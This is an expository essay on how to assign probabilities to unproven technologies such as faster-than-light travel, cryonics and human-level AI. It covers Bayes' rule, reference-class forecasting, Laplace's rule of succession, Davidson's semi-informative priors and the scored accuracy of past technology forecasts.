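# Estimating the probability of unproven technologies, and what examples in nature show

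## What a probability for an unproven technology refers to

People often give probabilities to technologies that nobody has built and that may turn out to be impossible. Current examples are faster-than-light travel and cryonics, the practice of freezing people soon after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Powered flight was in the same position in the nineteenth century, as was human-level AI (a machine that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human) for most of the twentieth. Governments choosing what research to fund, investors, and people considering a cryonics contract all act on such estimates, even if they never write them down. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but an unproven technology has no record of its own, so the estimate has to come from similar inventions, physics, partial results, and sometimes an example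 in nature.

People disagree about how much an example in nature should count. Some class human-level AI with faster-than-light travel and cryonics as speculation. FenderStratocaster, an anonymous forum commenter, made this common comparison bluntly, arguing that claiming a digital system could understand anything is like claiming we can outrun light through a wormhole, because neither claim has any evidence beyond thought experiments. The usual reply is that brains exist, so AI engineers are trying to reproduce something already found in the world, while the designer of a warp drive (a hypothetical engine that would beat light by bending space) does not know whether there is anything to reproduce. In an interview transcribed as Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, called the brain "the only existence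 proof we have" that general intelligence is possible.

### Credences and the terms around them

A person who gives faster-than-light travel a 1% chance is stating a *credence*, a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The laws of physics either permit such travel or they do not, so the 1% does not mean that spaceships outrun light one time in a hundred. In the same way, after someone has tossed and covered a coin, it is sensible to give heads a probability of a half even though the coin has already landed.

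*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that credences, which can look arbitrary, differ less from the probabilities of dice and roulette than they seem to. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns the description into a number. The usual description of a roulette wheel is that it is fair, and the rule gives every pocket the same chance. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that predicted the outcomes of the same wheels better, because they had a richer description of what the wheels were doing. Likewise, two people can give different probabilities for the same technology without either making an arithmetic error, because one has described it as a faster vehicle and the other as a device that known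 physics seems to forbid.

People often confuse several other terms in these arguments. A technology has *physical possibility* if the actual laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone could build it. For example, a voyage to the nearest star that lasts tens of thousands of years breaks no known law. *Feasibility* also requires that people could achieve it with attainable knowledge and resources if they tried. The Channel Tunnel was feasible for some time before anyone dug it.

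A *natural instance* is something in nature, which people did not make, that already has the capacity in question, as birds have the capacity to fly. Hassabis gave a less familiar case in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced. A protein folds into its working shape in milliseconds inside the body, so "somehow physics has solved this", and Hassabis inferred that the problem must have some structure that a learning program could find. His company's AlphaFold program went on to predict the shapes. (Strictly, nature folds proteins and does not predict how they will fold, so the capacity in nature and the capacity of the machine were not quite the same.)

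A *proof of concept* is an engineered demonstration that the principle, or part of it, works. Hassabis recalled DeepMind's early attempts to have a program learn the video game Pong from only the pixels on the screen. For what felt like six months, it did not win a single point. Then it began to win points, and later games. This gave the company a small working example of a method that almost nobody had tried on a large problem.

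A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate the probability of an outcome. The *base rate* is the share of those past cases that had that outcome. Höltgen gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably grouped her with women who carry a particular gene mutation and looked up what share of those women develop the disease. If they had grouped her differently, they could have given her a different figure.

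### Four questions inside "will it work?"

Someone who asks whether a technology "will work" may be asking any of four questions. Do the laws of nature permit it? Could people build it, with knowledge and resources they can attain? Would they succeed if they seriously tried? Will it exist by some date, say 2100? An effort to build a machine that people could build may still fail because the team picks the wrong design or runs out of money. Even if an effort would succeed, the technology won't exist by 2100 if nobody starts the work or if it starts too late.

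People mix these questions in real exchanges. In 2012 a reader asked the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram which science-fiction ideas, such as faster-than-light travel, he thought achievable within his lifetime, which is a question about a date. Wolfram (2012), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, answered that some things may be impossible, that AI would probably come gradually, and that something like cryonics might come suddenly. The first remark may concern physics and the other two concern how a technology arrives, but none gives the chance that it will arrive within his lifetime.

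The World of Weird Things post *why space exploration doomers keep having public tantrums* (2025) described an essay that made a bigger jump, from the lack of any promising design or prototype for a warp drive to the conclusion that people will stay in the solar system forever. A missing prototype is decent evidence about what people can build soon, but it is much weaker evidence about what physics permits, and it hardly settles what people could build in a thousand years. The post called the confident "never" ridiculous but also declined to promise that interstellar travel will ever work. These positions are consistent because each rejects a certainty.

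The fourth question connects to the other three through a product. With the upright bar read as "given that":

P(exists by 2100) = P(possible) × P(feasible | possible) × P(effort would succeed | feasible) × P(exists by 2100 | effort would succeed)

The product is exact because each condition implies the ones before it. If people have built a machine by 2100, then an effort to build it succeeded, so the machine was feasible, so physics allowed it. The conditional form also shows where each doubt belongs. Somebody who doubts that physics allows the machine should lower the first factor, then estimate the second assuming that physics does allow it, to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

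Here are two people's invented numbers for some unnamed technology.

| Question | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Do the laws of nature permit it? | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| If so, could people build it? | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| If so, would a serious effort succeed? | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| If so, would it exist by 2100? | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.0018 |

The optimist and the sceptic agree about the physics, but their estimates of the outcome differ a hundredfold. Neither holds an especially wild view on any one factor, but the gaps of eightfold, fivefold and two-and-a-half-fold multiply. If somebody discovered a natural instance and both people raised the first factor from 0.9 to 1, leaving the rest alone, the optimist would move from 0.18 to 0.20 and the sceptic from 0.0018 to 0.002, so their estimates would still differ a hundredfold. To bring them together, the natural instance would have to bear on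 whether people can build the technology. Faster-than-light travel is different, because most of the doubt there is about the first factor.

Survey answers can depend heavily on which question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year gap exists because full automation also requires firms to deploy the machines. Framing may account for some of the rest, since changing it within a single definition could move the answers by ten to 15 years. The survey's dates are now old, as prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s by early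 2026. The review also notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all the disagreement.

### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.1 is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

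new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives a technology a 0.1 credence of being feasible, and a laboratory then shows a small version that runs for a minute. Suppose also that the chance of such a demonstration by now was 60% if the full technology is feasible and 10% if it is not, since a technology that can't work at full scale may still work on a small one. The likelihood ratio is then 6, the odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, and the credence rises to 0.4. If laboratories had tried and failed, the ratio would have been 40% over 90%, and the credence would have dropped to about 0.05. The success moves the credence further than the failure would have because success was less likely beforehand.

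Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a technology works should not change the probability we assign to it. Enthusiasts' confidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because inventors were confident about flying machines that failed as well as ones that flew. No evidence can change a credence of exactly 0, because zero times any ratio is still zero. Someone who gives faster-than-light travel no chance would therefore have to disbelieve even a working prototype.

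Nobody has statistics on how often infeasible technologies produce encouraging demonstrations, so the 10% in the example would itself be a judgement. Changing it to 5% gives a final credence of 0.57, and changing it to 20% gives 0.25.

### Whether any number is warranted

Given a spread like that, some philosophers say no single number is warranted. They think a set of probabilities, or a range such as 0.25 to 0.57, represents the state of belief better, and they call such states *imprecise credences*. The view is attractive because a single number doesn't show how much a person knows. Someone who gives 0.1 to a particular face of a fair ten-sided die and 0.1 to a new kind of engine working reports the same number for both, but knows nearly everything relevant about the die and very little about the engine.

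Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper object to giving such a probability at all, not only to its precision. Whether a technology arrives depends on discoveries not yet made, and anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. Probabilities suit poker because the players know the deck. These critics argue that invention is more like a game in which new kinds of card keep turning up, so a probability for 2100 is a kind of prophecy.

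This argument is stronger against predictions of when a technology will arrive than against claims that it is physically possible. It gives no reason to withhold judgement on whether the laws of nature permit a machine, and some Popperians say flatly that no law rules out a thinking machine. People can also predict that someone will find an answer without knowing what it is. By Hassabis's account, when DeepMind took up the protein problem, most people thought a solution was at least ten or twenty years away. Their forecast was meaningful enough to turn out wrong, although a Popperian can fairly cite that error as support for the argument.

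The main answer to both objections is that people have to act, and their actions imply something about their credences. Höltgen gives the example of an umbrella. Carrying it causes 1 unit of annoyance on a dry day, going without it causes 3 units on a wet day, and otherwise there is no annoyance. If the probability of rain is *p*, the expected annoyance is 1 − *p* with the umbrella and 3*p* without it, so carrying it is better when *p* is above 0.25. A person with those preferences who leaves it at home has acted as though the chance of rain were below a quarter, whatever they say about the limits of forecasting. Similarly, if the managers of a research fund weigh only expected value and turn down a $10 million project whose success they would value at $1 billion, they have acted as though its chance of success were below 1%.

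The decision implies a bound on the probability, though, so a range is often enough. If the managers' range for the project is 2% to 10%, all of it is above the threshold and they should pay. If it is 0.1% to 5%, the range straddles the threshold. Someone who accepts imprecise credences then needs a further rule, such as judging each option by its worst case, while someone who requires precise credences has to pick a point in the range, with little evidence to favor one over another. So it seems best to state the range and argue about its width only where the width would change the decision.

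Sarma and colleagues recommend that government planners stop debating precise probabilities about AI and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Defence planners already do this without waiting for agreement on the odds. This approach still requires rough credences, because judging a scenario plausible means roughly estimating its probability. For example, no defence ministry prepares for an attack by warp drive, presumably because its planners do not find one plausible.

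Whether a single technology arrives or not, the outcome can't show that 0.1 was the right credence. Höltgen's test is calibration, which applies to sets of predictions. The probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur, so about 60 of 100 claims given a probability of 0.6 should come true. The claims can come from different subjects, so a forecast about a one-off technology can be tested as part of a larger set. A forecaster who gave every proposed invention the same base rate might be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Few AI forecasts have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. Anyone who wants to test a probability for 2100 within their lifetime has to use forecasts about older technologies instead.

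## Choosing a reference class and a starting probability

Forecasters usually get a starting probability for a project by looking at how similar projects turned out, a method called *reference class forecasting*. They choose a reference class, find out how many of its projects succeeded and how long they took, and then decide where the new project belongs among those outcomes.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in Israel in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long they would need to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished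 and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, after the education ministry had lost interest.

Fox had written down an estimate of about two years, a few minutes before he recalled facts that made it look unrealistic. Like everyone else, he had judged from the team's own plan and pace, which Kahneman calls the *inside view*. The *outside view* uses the record of other teams. A sensible forecast would have started from that record, with a 40% chance of never finishing and seven to ten years otherwise, and then been made slightly more pessimistic because of Fox's rating of the team.

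### One technology, many classes

Fox had an obvious reference class, since other people had written curricula, but unproven technologies rarely have one. In 1900, someone estimating the chance of powered flight could have grouped it with earlier powered flying machines, none of which had carried a pilot under control. They could also have grouped it with railways and steamships, where engineers had succeeded, or with ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949 as the *problem of the reference class*. A single event belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability depends on which one is used.

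Höltgen follows the philosopher Alan Hájek in separating two versions of the reference class problem. The first is a problem for people who think every event has a single true probability, because nothing seems to make one class the true one. The second is practical, because anyone who wants a number has to pick a class. Hájek responds that probabilities are always conditional on a description. There may be no such thing as the chance that John Smith will live to 61, only the chance given, for example, that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. Höltgen points out that even this doesn't settle the number, because two mortality tables can give different rates for the same description.

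Höltgen himself thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods are accurate on average over different sets of events, so he thinks people should choose a method they expect to be accurate over the events they care about. This seems right for an insurer with thousands of policies. It helps much less with one unproven technology, where nobody has a long run of similar cases to check the method against. Höltgen concedes something similar when he says that we can't count on calibration over a few grave decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment.

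His mathematics also shows how long a record the check requires. Suppose a method's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases. His formula guarantees that at most about a tenth of samples of 200 cases would make the method look accurate to within 0.05. For samples of a dozen cases, the upper limit is 87%, which is too weak to be useful. Lists of comparable technologies tend to be nearer a dozen than 200, so the choice of class remains a judgement, and the best a forecaster can do is try several classes and see how far apart the answers are.

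### Laplace's rule of succession

The narrowest reference class for an unproven technology contains only attempts to build that technology. Its success rate is zero until an attempt succeeds, so using that rate as the probability would give every new invention no chance of working. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better rule, which he illustrated by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far.

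Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, that we don't know this chance, and that beforehand every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. There is a way to derive his rule without calculus. Imagine throwing a ball onto a long table so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere along the length. Its distance from the left end, as a share of the table's length, stands for the unknown chance. Each trial is another throw, which succeeds if the new ball stops to the left of the original one. After *n* failures, the original ball is the leftmost of *n* + 1 balls. The next throw succeeds only if the new ball becomes the leftmost of *n* + 2. Any of the *n* + 2 balls is equally likely to be leftmost, and the order of the earlier balls reveals nothing about where the new one will rank. So:

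chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures = 1 / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, then uses the share of successes as the probability of success on the next trial. If the sun has risen on all *n* days on record, the estimated chance that it rises the next day is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to human-level AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He counted from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and treated each year as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failing for 16 years in a row was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of success by the end of 2036 was therefore 16/81,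 or about 20%.

However, the same rule gives very odd results for 1956. With no failures yet, it puts the chance of success at 1/2 in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, over the first ten years. Very ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and the rule doesn't account for this.

The early figures also depend on how long we assume each trial lasts. For the same technology, the chance of success within ten years falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts one month. This choice stops mattering after decades of failure (with monthly trials, the chance for 2021 to 2036 is still 20%), but the excessive optimism remains, because under this rule the record of failure is the only reason to doubt that next year will bring success. Davidson compares this to seeing that a new building has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for one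 more. We know before learning the building's age that most buildings last much longer.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's structure but makes four choices explicit. The *trial* is the unit of effort that might bring success, at first one calendar year. The *start date* is when serious attempts began, since failures before then tell us little. The *first-trial probability* is the probability, before any attempt, that the first trial succeeds. The *number of virtual successes* sets how strongly the forecaster holds to that probability as failures accumulate. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a starting probability that draws on some general knowledge about research but not on how well AI systems perform.

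The formula follows from the imaginary record. Write *p* for the first-trial probability, and suppose that the record starts with one virtual success. For successes to make up a share *p* of the record, it must contain 1/*p* imaginary trials in total. After *n* real failures there are 1/*p* + *n* trials and still one success, so:

chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures = 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

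Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With *p* = 1/100 and the same 64 failed years, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(100 + 64), or 1/164. The chance of failing for 16 more years is 163/164 × 164/165 × … × 178/179, which cancels to 163/179. The chance of success by the end of 2036 is 16/179, or about 8.9%, less than half the figure from Laplace's rule.

The table applies the formula to other starting figures. The third column shows the probability someone would have given in 1956 for the first 16 years, and the last column shows the probability they should have given for 2021 to 2036.

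| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | Chance in 16 years, with no failures yet | Chance in 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.6% | 1.5% |

On these numbers, 64 years of failure in AI research can't alone justify a very low probability of success soon, though people often argue that they do. The failures should greatly reduce an optimist's confidence, but they hardly affect the estimate of someone who expected the work to take a thousand years. A person who gave 1% for 2036 must have thought before the research began that it would probably take many centuries, and they should defend that belief directly.

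The other two inputs usually matter less. With more virtual successes, each failure lowers the estimate less; with *v* of them, the formula is 1/(1/*p* + *n*/*v*). Davidson chose a value by asking which revisions look sensible. If someone starts at 1/100 and then sees a century of failure, their estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. He found the last two unreasonable and preferred values between a half and one. Using a half would lower the 8.9% to 6.4%. A higher value would suit a technology with many close relatives of similar difficulty, because the starting probability would then be more trustworthy.

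Moving the start date to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the 8.9% to 12%. The start date could also be much earlier, since people have tried to automate their work since the first civilisations. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial lowers the figure to 0.22%, but this gives a year of the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials, and the probability was 4% to 5%.

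### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability is therefore the most important input, and it has to come from reference classes. Davidson used four and called all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He listed 11 achievements from such fields, with a median completion time of 75 years. From this he drew a cautious estimate of 1/300 (a 25% chance of success in the first century of work) and an optimistic one of 1/50 (a 50% chance in the first 50 years). He thought estimates below 1/3000 were hard to defend.

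Another class contains the transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020. He counted about ten. If each had a high chance of arriving each year, we should expect several per decade, but he expected less than half of one, so he capped the first-trial probability at about 1/100. A third class contains inventions that transformed work and society. He assumed that history contains two changes on that scale and arrived at a cap of 1/130.

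The best data came from famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolve about one in 170 of them in a given year. He trusted this class least, though, because proving a theorem isn't much like building a thinking machine. It seems common for the classes with good records to contain things unlike the new technology, while the classes that resemble it contain only a few hand-picked cases.

He informally combined the four into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems, the time between the first idea of a machine and its construction (for flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers), and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions". He did not work out what probabilities these would give. The ancient ambitions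 would presumably give a low one, although at least one of them, flying to the Moon, has been achieved.

### Whether "feasible" assumes the answer

The class with the most weight has the word "feasible" in its name, but whether people can build the technology is a large part of what we want to know. We know the 11 past achievements were feasible because people achieved them, and nobody could have sorted them from the failures as confidently in advance. The word "serious" also relies on hindsight. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, which we now call unserious partly because it didn't work.

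So the reference class is evidence only about how long success takes when the technology is feasible and a capable field pursues it. Of the four questions in the previous section, it helps answer whether an effort would succeed and by what date, but not whether nature permits the machine or whether people could build it. If the 25% chance for the first century is conditional in this way, someone whose credence in feasibility is 0.9 should arrive at about 22%. Someone whose credence is 0.1 should arrive at 2.5%, and the list of past achievements gives them no reason to raise their credence in feasibility.

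Davidson knew his list was biased, and his cautious estimate tries to correct for it. The correction is quite large. If the median achievement took 75 years, more than half took under a century, so lowering the figure to 25% has the same effect as assuming that most comparable programmes fail. He also gave separate weight to the hypothesis that human-level AI is impossible. To justify calling it feasible, he cited the opinion of most relevant experts and argued that humans are an "existence proof" of general intelligence. These may be good reasons, but they come from outside the reference class, and they account for much of the distinction between AI and other bold ideas.

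This is clearest in his answer to people who worry that the same method would give a decent chance of finding the philosopher's stone. He replied that the inputs would differ, because alchemy has a much earlier start date, deserves a much higher initial probability of being impossible, and now employs hardly anyone. I think this reply succeeds, but it means that the formula can separate sound ambitions from hopeless ones only after someone has judged which are which.

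A better class would use only features that people could have seen at the time, such as "a machine that an organised field had been openly trying to build for ten years". Somebody would then have to count the failures as carefully as the successes. Davidson suggested a related project of collecting bold technological predictions from about 1850 to 1920 and seeing what share came true.

### Whether years of research are trials

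A more basic objection is that research doesn't consist of trials. Rolls of a die are independent, but the AI researchers of 1990 built on the work of 1970, and nobody could have produced human-level AI in 1957 however lucky they were. There is also no natural unit for a trial, which could be a year, a month, or a researcher's working life.

We can solve the problem of units by fixing the chance of success over a long period and working backwards to the first-trial probability. Suppose we choose a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. This requires a first-trial probability of 1/301 with yearly trials, or 1/3601 with monthly trials. After 64 years of failure, both give a 4.2% chance of success in the next 16 years. Laplace's rule doesn't allow this because it sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, however short the trial is.

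To address the objection that progress is cumulative, Davidson also tried models in which researchers must solve several separate problems. These give almost no chance of success in the early years and a higher chance later. If the chance over the first century stays the same, the probability of success by 2036 is 5.4% with two problems and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. He concluded that assuming a constant chance per year is unrealistic but has little effect on the estimate.

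This assumes we don't know how many problems remain. If we knew that three independent problems were unsolved after 64 years, and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of solving all three by 2036 would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Someone who claims to know what current machines lack therefore has a reason to depart from the formula, if the claim is right and the missing parts are independent.

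The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson repeated the calculation, first counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, then each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both had been growing fast, so each year contained more trials. The central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with researcher years and to 15% with computing power, although part of the second increase came from a later start date. A rule about units can't determine which of these quantities drives progress.

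Counting inputs in this way also risks double counting. A forecaster might choose a high first-trial probability because AI research is growing quickly, and then count that growth again as extra trials. Davidson replied that he had set the first-trial probability with ordinary research fields in mind. He took 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate, based on the historical growth of American research, and designed the calculation so that a field growing at that rate would get the same answer as before. He put AI's total growth at about 11% a year, and only the part above 4.3% raises the estimate.

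Everyone who chooses a first-trial probability today also knows that AI researchers did not succeed in the twentieth century. If this knowledge lowers the starting figure, and the formula then lowers it again for the same 64 years without success, the estimate counts the same failures twice and will be too low. To avoid this, Davidson asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into AI and that it had not yet succeeded. This is the right question, but it is doubtful that anyone can set aside the history well enough to answer it.

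### The forecast of 2021 and later ones

Davidson's final figures average over the three kinds of trial. As of the end of 2020, he gave human-level AI an 8% chance by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). His definition also requires that the machine cost no more than a human doing the same work. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the method by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives further values from his central curve: about 6% by 2030, about 11% by 2050, and 50% only after 2100. It also gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is the resulting chance by 2036 with yearly trials. The error matters because a first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15% by 2036.

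Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than Davidson's method suggests. The RAND review discussed earlier put the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s as of early 2026. Some of the gap may come from easier definitions, but most of it is probably because Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, and what AI researchers expect. He listed these omissions and offered his result as a starting point for others to adjust using that evidence.

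Bayes' rule shows how strong the added evidence must be to justify a higher estimate. Davidson calculated that if 2025 also ended without human-level AI, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Market traders still treated human-level AI as a future event in early 2026, so 4.6% is now the fairer starting point. Someone who starts there and today thinks success by 2036 is as likely as not has moved from odds of about 1 to 21 to even odds. They must therefore think that the progress they have seen is about 21 times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Someone who started from 1% would need a ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

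## How past technology forecasts turned out

Another way to get a starting probability is to collect past technology forecasts that specified a date and count how many came true. Researchers have done this several times since 2002, and the share that came true ranged from 3% to 76%.

### What the scorers found

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They named 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for his 2002 paper *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower. The experts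 gave some of their best ratings to satellite broadcasts into homes and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they had meant a lower chance, perhaps 65% to 90%, for each innovation. He rejected this reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each innovation on the first list should have had a chance above 83%. Kahn and Wiener therefore expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time.

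In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and her team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents by organisations such as NASA, the United Nations and RAND, and were able to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the error in the predicted date was no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded, compared with 41% of forecasts about demographics and 18% of those about the economy.

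Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. That conclusion is too strong for forecasts based on expert opinion, which succeeded only 17% of the time. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence that it was worse. With 58 expert forecasts, a shortfall of four points could easily be chance, but that doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing. Forecasts that extended a measured trend did much better, succeeding 49% of the time.

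Other studies scored narrower groups. Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018) looked at what writers in the 1990s expected armies to have by 2020. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, scored predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned that work for Open Philanthropy, discussed the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. The programmer Dan Luu scored people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, although many had made predictions too vague or too far in the future to score.

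| Study | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins, technology only | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | Experts' assessment of each statement's accuracy | Average accuracy of 0.76 |
| Leech | Scorers' judgement of each prediction | Asimov and Clarke about 50%, Heinlein about 35% |
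| Luu | Prediction true as written | Patrick Dixon 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7%, Michio Kaku 3% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread comes from vague wording. Albright's judges agreed most about forecasts with a clear meaning, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Mullins checked a forecast, from a 1964 RAND study, that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942, so her team assumed they had probably misunderstood the forecast. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The scorers marked him wrong because they thought he meant travel for ordinary passengers. If he meant any human spaceflight, his forecast came true in 1961.

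Lenient scoring can matter even more. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and admirer of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, counted 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", which gives 86%. Luu checked the list that Diamandis cited and got 7%. He also scored nine predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge. About half were right as written, but seven or eight were right if a prediction only had to get the general direction right. Kott and Perconti's 0.76 is hard to compare with these figures because an average accuracy can include partial credit for forecasts that did not fully come true.

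Mullins's rule also allows a larger error for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as correct, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. This may partly explain why she found that longer forecasts were no less accurate, with a success rate of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty.

Accuracy also varied widely by field. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but its data did not explain why. The economist John Kay suggests one reason in discussing the 1967 forecasts. Anyone who assumed that earlier rates of progress would continue would have expected far too much in materials, transport and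 medicines, and too little only in electronics. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress everywhere will do well in whichever field does progress rapidly, so the 80% may reflect little special insight into computers.

Kurzweil applied that assumption to life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual gain in the United States at the time at about 0.2 years per year, and the predicted acceleration did not happen.

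Developments already under way are also easier to predict. Lasers, satellites and computers existed in 1967, and Kahn and Wiener's four best-rated forecasts were about wider uses for them. Leech's team tried to allow for this by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's record because many of the predictions were detailed and not obvious. He thought Heinlein's record was worse than 35% suggests, since some of the successes were predictions like the absence of time travel.

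This makes it risky to use a hit rate from one of these studies as the probability for a new machine. For example, the 80% for computing may not apply to human-level AI, because the well-rated computing forecasts were mostly about the spread of machines that already worked. Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the large scoring studies shared many limitations. Open Philanthropy also found Mullins's results hard to learn from, even though it had commissioned them.

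### Wrong about "soon" and wrong about "never"

In the scored data, forecasters wrongly said that a technology would arrive soon much more often than they wrongly said that one would never work. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had not arrived by 2000. Mullins analyzed 423 forecasts on all subjects, after dropping 12 extreme cases. Of these 423, 152 succeeded, 84 described events that happened outside the allowed dates, and 187 described events that had not happened.

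Mullins nevertheless reports that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues report the same for technology. But comparing predicted dates with actual dates leaves out events that never happened, which can make the results badly misleading. Among Mullins's 58 expert forecasts, only 19 of the events happened, on average about six years earlier than predicted. Those 19 alone would make the experts look too cautious, even though the other 39 events had not happened.

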